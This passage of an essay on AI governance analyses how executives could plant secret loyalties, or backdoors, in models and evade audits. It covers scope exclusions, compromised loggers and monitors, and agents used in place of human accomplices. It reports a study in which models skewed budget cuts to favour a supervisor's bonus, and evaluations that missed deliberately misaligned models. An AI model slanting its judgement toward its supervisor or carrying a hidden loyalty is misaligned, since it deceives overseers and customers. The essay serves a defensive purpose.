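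The auditor should keep a dated list of what she asked for and what the company refused, and include it in her findings. Leaders might respond by replacing her. To discourage this, the company could agree in advance that a departing auditor may publish her reasons for leaving, and that her successor must read her files before starting work.

### The scope leaves out nothing important

Leaders decide which models the record covers, so the easiest way round it may be to exclude some, such as experimental models or versions adapted for a single customer. They might need no accomplices, since every employee could follow the policy honestly. An auditor would find no missing entries, because the policy wouldn't require any for the excluded models.

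There can be good reasons for such exclusions. Logging slows research, and a military customer may not want an AI company's auditors near its systems. But a model version made for one large customer is an obvious target for a secret loyalty, because a principal who wanted to influence a ministry would gain more from the ministry's own version than from the public one.

Leadership can exclude something from the record without a conspiracy, but the exclusion is hard to hide because everyone who applies the policy knows about it. The company should put the policy in the witnessed log and give each exclusion a named owner, a reason and an expiry date. An outsider should have to sign each new exclusion. The company can still log a commitment to a confidential customer's model, even if a separate auditor with the right security clearance has to open it.

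As with internal models, no output from an excluded model should be used in training a covered one. Staff who transferred such data would know about it, though they might see nothing wrong with it.

### How many people would have to know

The table gives a rough estimate of the fewest people an executive would need in each case. It doesn't count the executive, and it assumes that the company has only internal controls. The last column lists a change that would make the attack harder.

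| Assumption | Accomplices who know the purpose | Others who must obey or not ask | A change that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run passes through the logger | 1 engineer | Cluster administrators, purchasing staff | Log confidential projects too |
| The logger's code is honest | 1 or 2 engineers | Anyone who reviews the code | An outsider reads and signs each version |
| Key holders can refuse | None, if they are deceived | The key holders | Signers examine the data separately |
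| The deployed model is the logged one | 1 engineer with access to the servers | Staff on duty | Servers load only logged weights and prompts |
| The auditor is independent | 1 person who answers her questions | Colleagues who know the true answers | Evidence from outside the company |
| The scope leaves out nothing important | None | Everyone who follows the policy | An outsider approves exclusions |

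The executive could get round the record without breaking all six assumptions. With one engineer's help, he could train a loyalty into an excluded model and give that model to an important customer, without involving any key holder or logger.

Adding accomplices makes a secret harder to keep. Suppose that each one has an independent 5% chance of reporting the plan in any year. With n accomplices, the chance that it stays secret for t years is

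0.95^(n × t)

Over three years, this is 86% with one accomplice, 63% with three and 21% with ten. So controls that raise the number of accomplices from one to three help moderately, and those that raise it to ten help a great deal.

These figures are probably too optimistic for the defenders, because executives choose the people least likely to report them. At FTX, Singh was a childhood friend of Bankman-Fried's brother. The four members of the inner circle shared many ideals and lived together in a penthouse in the Bahamas. The exchange operated for three and a half years. Quinn Emanuel explains that its secret came out after rumours about Alameda's finances led customers to withdraw their money. A secretly loyal model may never be exposed this way, because no rush of customers would require the company to produce something it no longer has.

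The circle broke up quickly after FTX failed. On 23 December 2022, six weeks after the bankruptcy, a court entered judgments against Ellison and Wang with their consent. Accomplices who keep quiet while a scheme is succeeding may cooperate with investigators once it fails. Investigators can then check their accounts against a record that outsiders have preserved.

### Whether deterrence works on executives

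Banerjee and Kwon's team disagree more about what to emphasise in response to the danger from executives than about the danger itself. In his essay on secretly loyal AIs, Banerjee makes deterrence a large part of the defence. If investigators trace a loyalty to the person who installed it, the company can dismiss that person and others can prosecute, so the same attacker doesn't get a second attempt. An accidental misalignment has no culprit, and the next training run may produce it again for the same reasons. He thinks companies only have to make an attack difficult and risky enough that a rational person won't try it. To do this, they need a credible way to detect attacks and a credible response.

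He estimates that auditors would have to test for about 25 high-priority principals, including senior executives and officials. Counting every technical insider with access to training would add 500 to 2,000 lower-priority principals.

The argument is much stronger for engineers than for executives. Banerjee himself says that senior executives can bypass security and monitoring requirements. Banerjee and Aarne add that leaders may face "unprecedented temptation or pressure" to subvert their systems during a sudden jump in capability, which is also when a loyal model would be most valuable to them. The legal risk is uncertain too. Banerjee and Aarne think prosecutors would probably rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in cases with no foreign government behind them. As far as they know, no court has tested whether that law covers employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model,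 and a chief executive has broader access than anyone else.

Catching an executive also achieves little unless somebody can remove him. A board could do so if he doesn't control it. Otherwise a regulator or a court would have to act, which may take years. A court sentenced Sam Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion, but only after FTX had collapsed.

Kwon and colleagues recommend zero-trust governance for access to the training pipeline, and explicitly include executives. Under zero trust, a system checks every request for access, whoever makes it and wherever it comes from. A chief executive who wanted to add a dataset would need the same approvals as a new engineer. They also warn that an attacker with access to the pipeline could compromise the monitoring system, so defenders may need monitors from an independent source.

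The person who administers the access system normally reports to the executives it restricts. If the chief executive can order that person to change the rules, he can remove his own restrictions. An outsider should therefore have to approve any change that widens an executive's access, and the system should record emergency overrides in the witnessed log as they happen.

Strict access rules and deterrence work best together. The rules force an executive to ask more people for help, and those people have much more to lose than to gain. An engineer who helps install a loyalty risks prison for somebody else's benefit. A confidential way to contact the auditor, along with lenient treatment for the first accomplice to come forward, would make it riskier for an executive to ask at all. Deterrence alone doesn't seem enough to stop leaders, but it might deprive them of the help they need, as long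 as that help has to come from people.

### When AI agents do the engineering

That condition is becoming less certain. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies are delegating research to AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. It reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of November 2026. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of them. Senior people, including chief executives and chief scientists, still make major decisions, such as whether to release a model.

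If this continues, companies will automate engineers' work before executives' work. Most of the accomplices in the table are engineers, who might refuse an executive's order, so an executive could end up needing no human accomplices. An agent might also refuse to help install a secret loyalty, but Banerjee notes that senior staff can use versions of a model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. The company should therefore log every use of those versions and require a second person to approve it.

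An order to an agent leaves a written record, which a private conversation with an engineer may not. Banerjee expects attackers to use automated researchers, and points out that they would then have to instruct the agents in words a monitor can read. It should be easier to monitor what people ask of agents than to judge everything the agents do. At FTX, instructions disappeared along with the messages that contained them. An AI company could send a cryptographic commitment to each instruction directly to the witnessed log before the agent begins work.

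Agents may also tolerate controls that people would resent and might resign over. A company could record everything an agent reads and writes, give it access to only one file for ten minutes, and make it wait for approval before each change to a training run. Agents can also check one another cheaply. Banerjee argues that a loyalty in one company's model is unlikely to appear in another's, so an auditor could have models from several developers review the same dataset. The auditor should run these models herself, because leaders could edit the findings of reviewers they control.

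Even an honest reviewing agent may favour the person it works for. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) gave eight models a fictional company's accounts and asked how much to spend on projects such as research. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if income reached a target, and cutting the spending would raise income. Two sentences in the system prompt specified whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. So and Imas instructed all the models to be objective.

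Models that reported to the chief executive cut an extra 8.1% of the budget on average when income was just below the target rather than just above it. Models that reported to the auditor cut an extra 4.3%. The gap of 3.8 points is weak evidence by itself (p = 0.065). The difference was clearer in a follow-up with four models, where cuts rose by 12.2 points when the bonus went to the model's supervisor and by 4.2 when it went to another executive. The effect also varied a lot between models. In the main test, five of the eight responded significantly to the chief executive's bonus, and several of the eight were small or older.

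These results suggest that the sentence naming an agent's supervisor can affect its judgement. They don't show that a reviewing agent would hide a secret loyalty, because recommending a budget cut is very different from approving poisoned data. A company should record the reviewer's full prompt, including the sentence that names its supervisor, and the auditor could repeat a sample of reviews with agents that report to her. She can't assume that an agent that has passed safety tests is trustworthy. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

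Commercial pressure may lead even a company with honest leaders to remove human approvals. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Each approval adds to that delay, so a company in a close race has a reason to let another agent do the approving. The executives may only want to save time, but a later leader who wanted to get round the record would have one fewer person to persuade.
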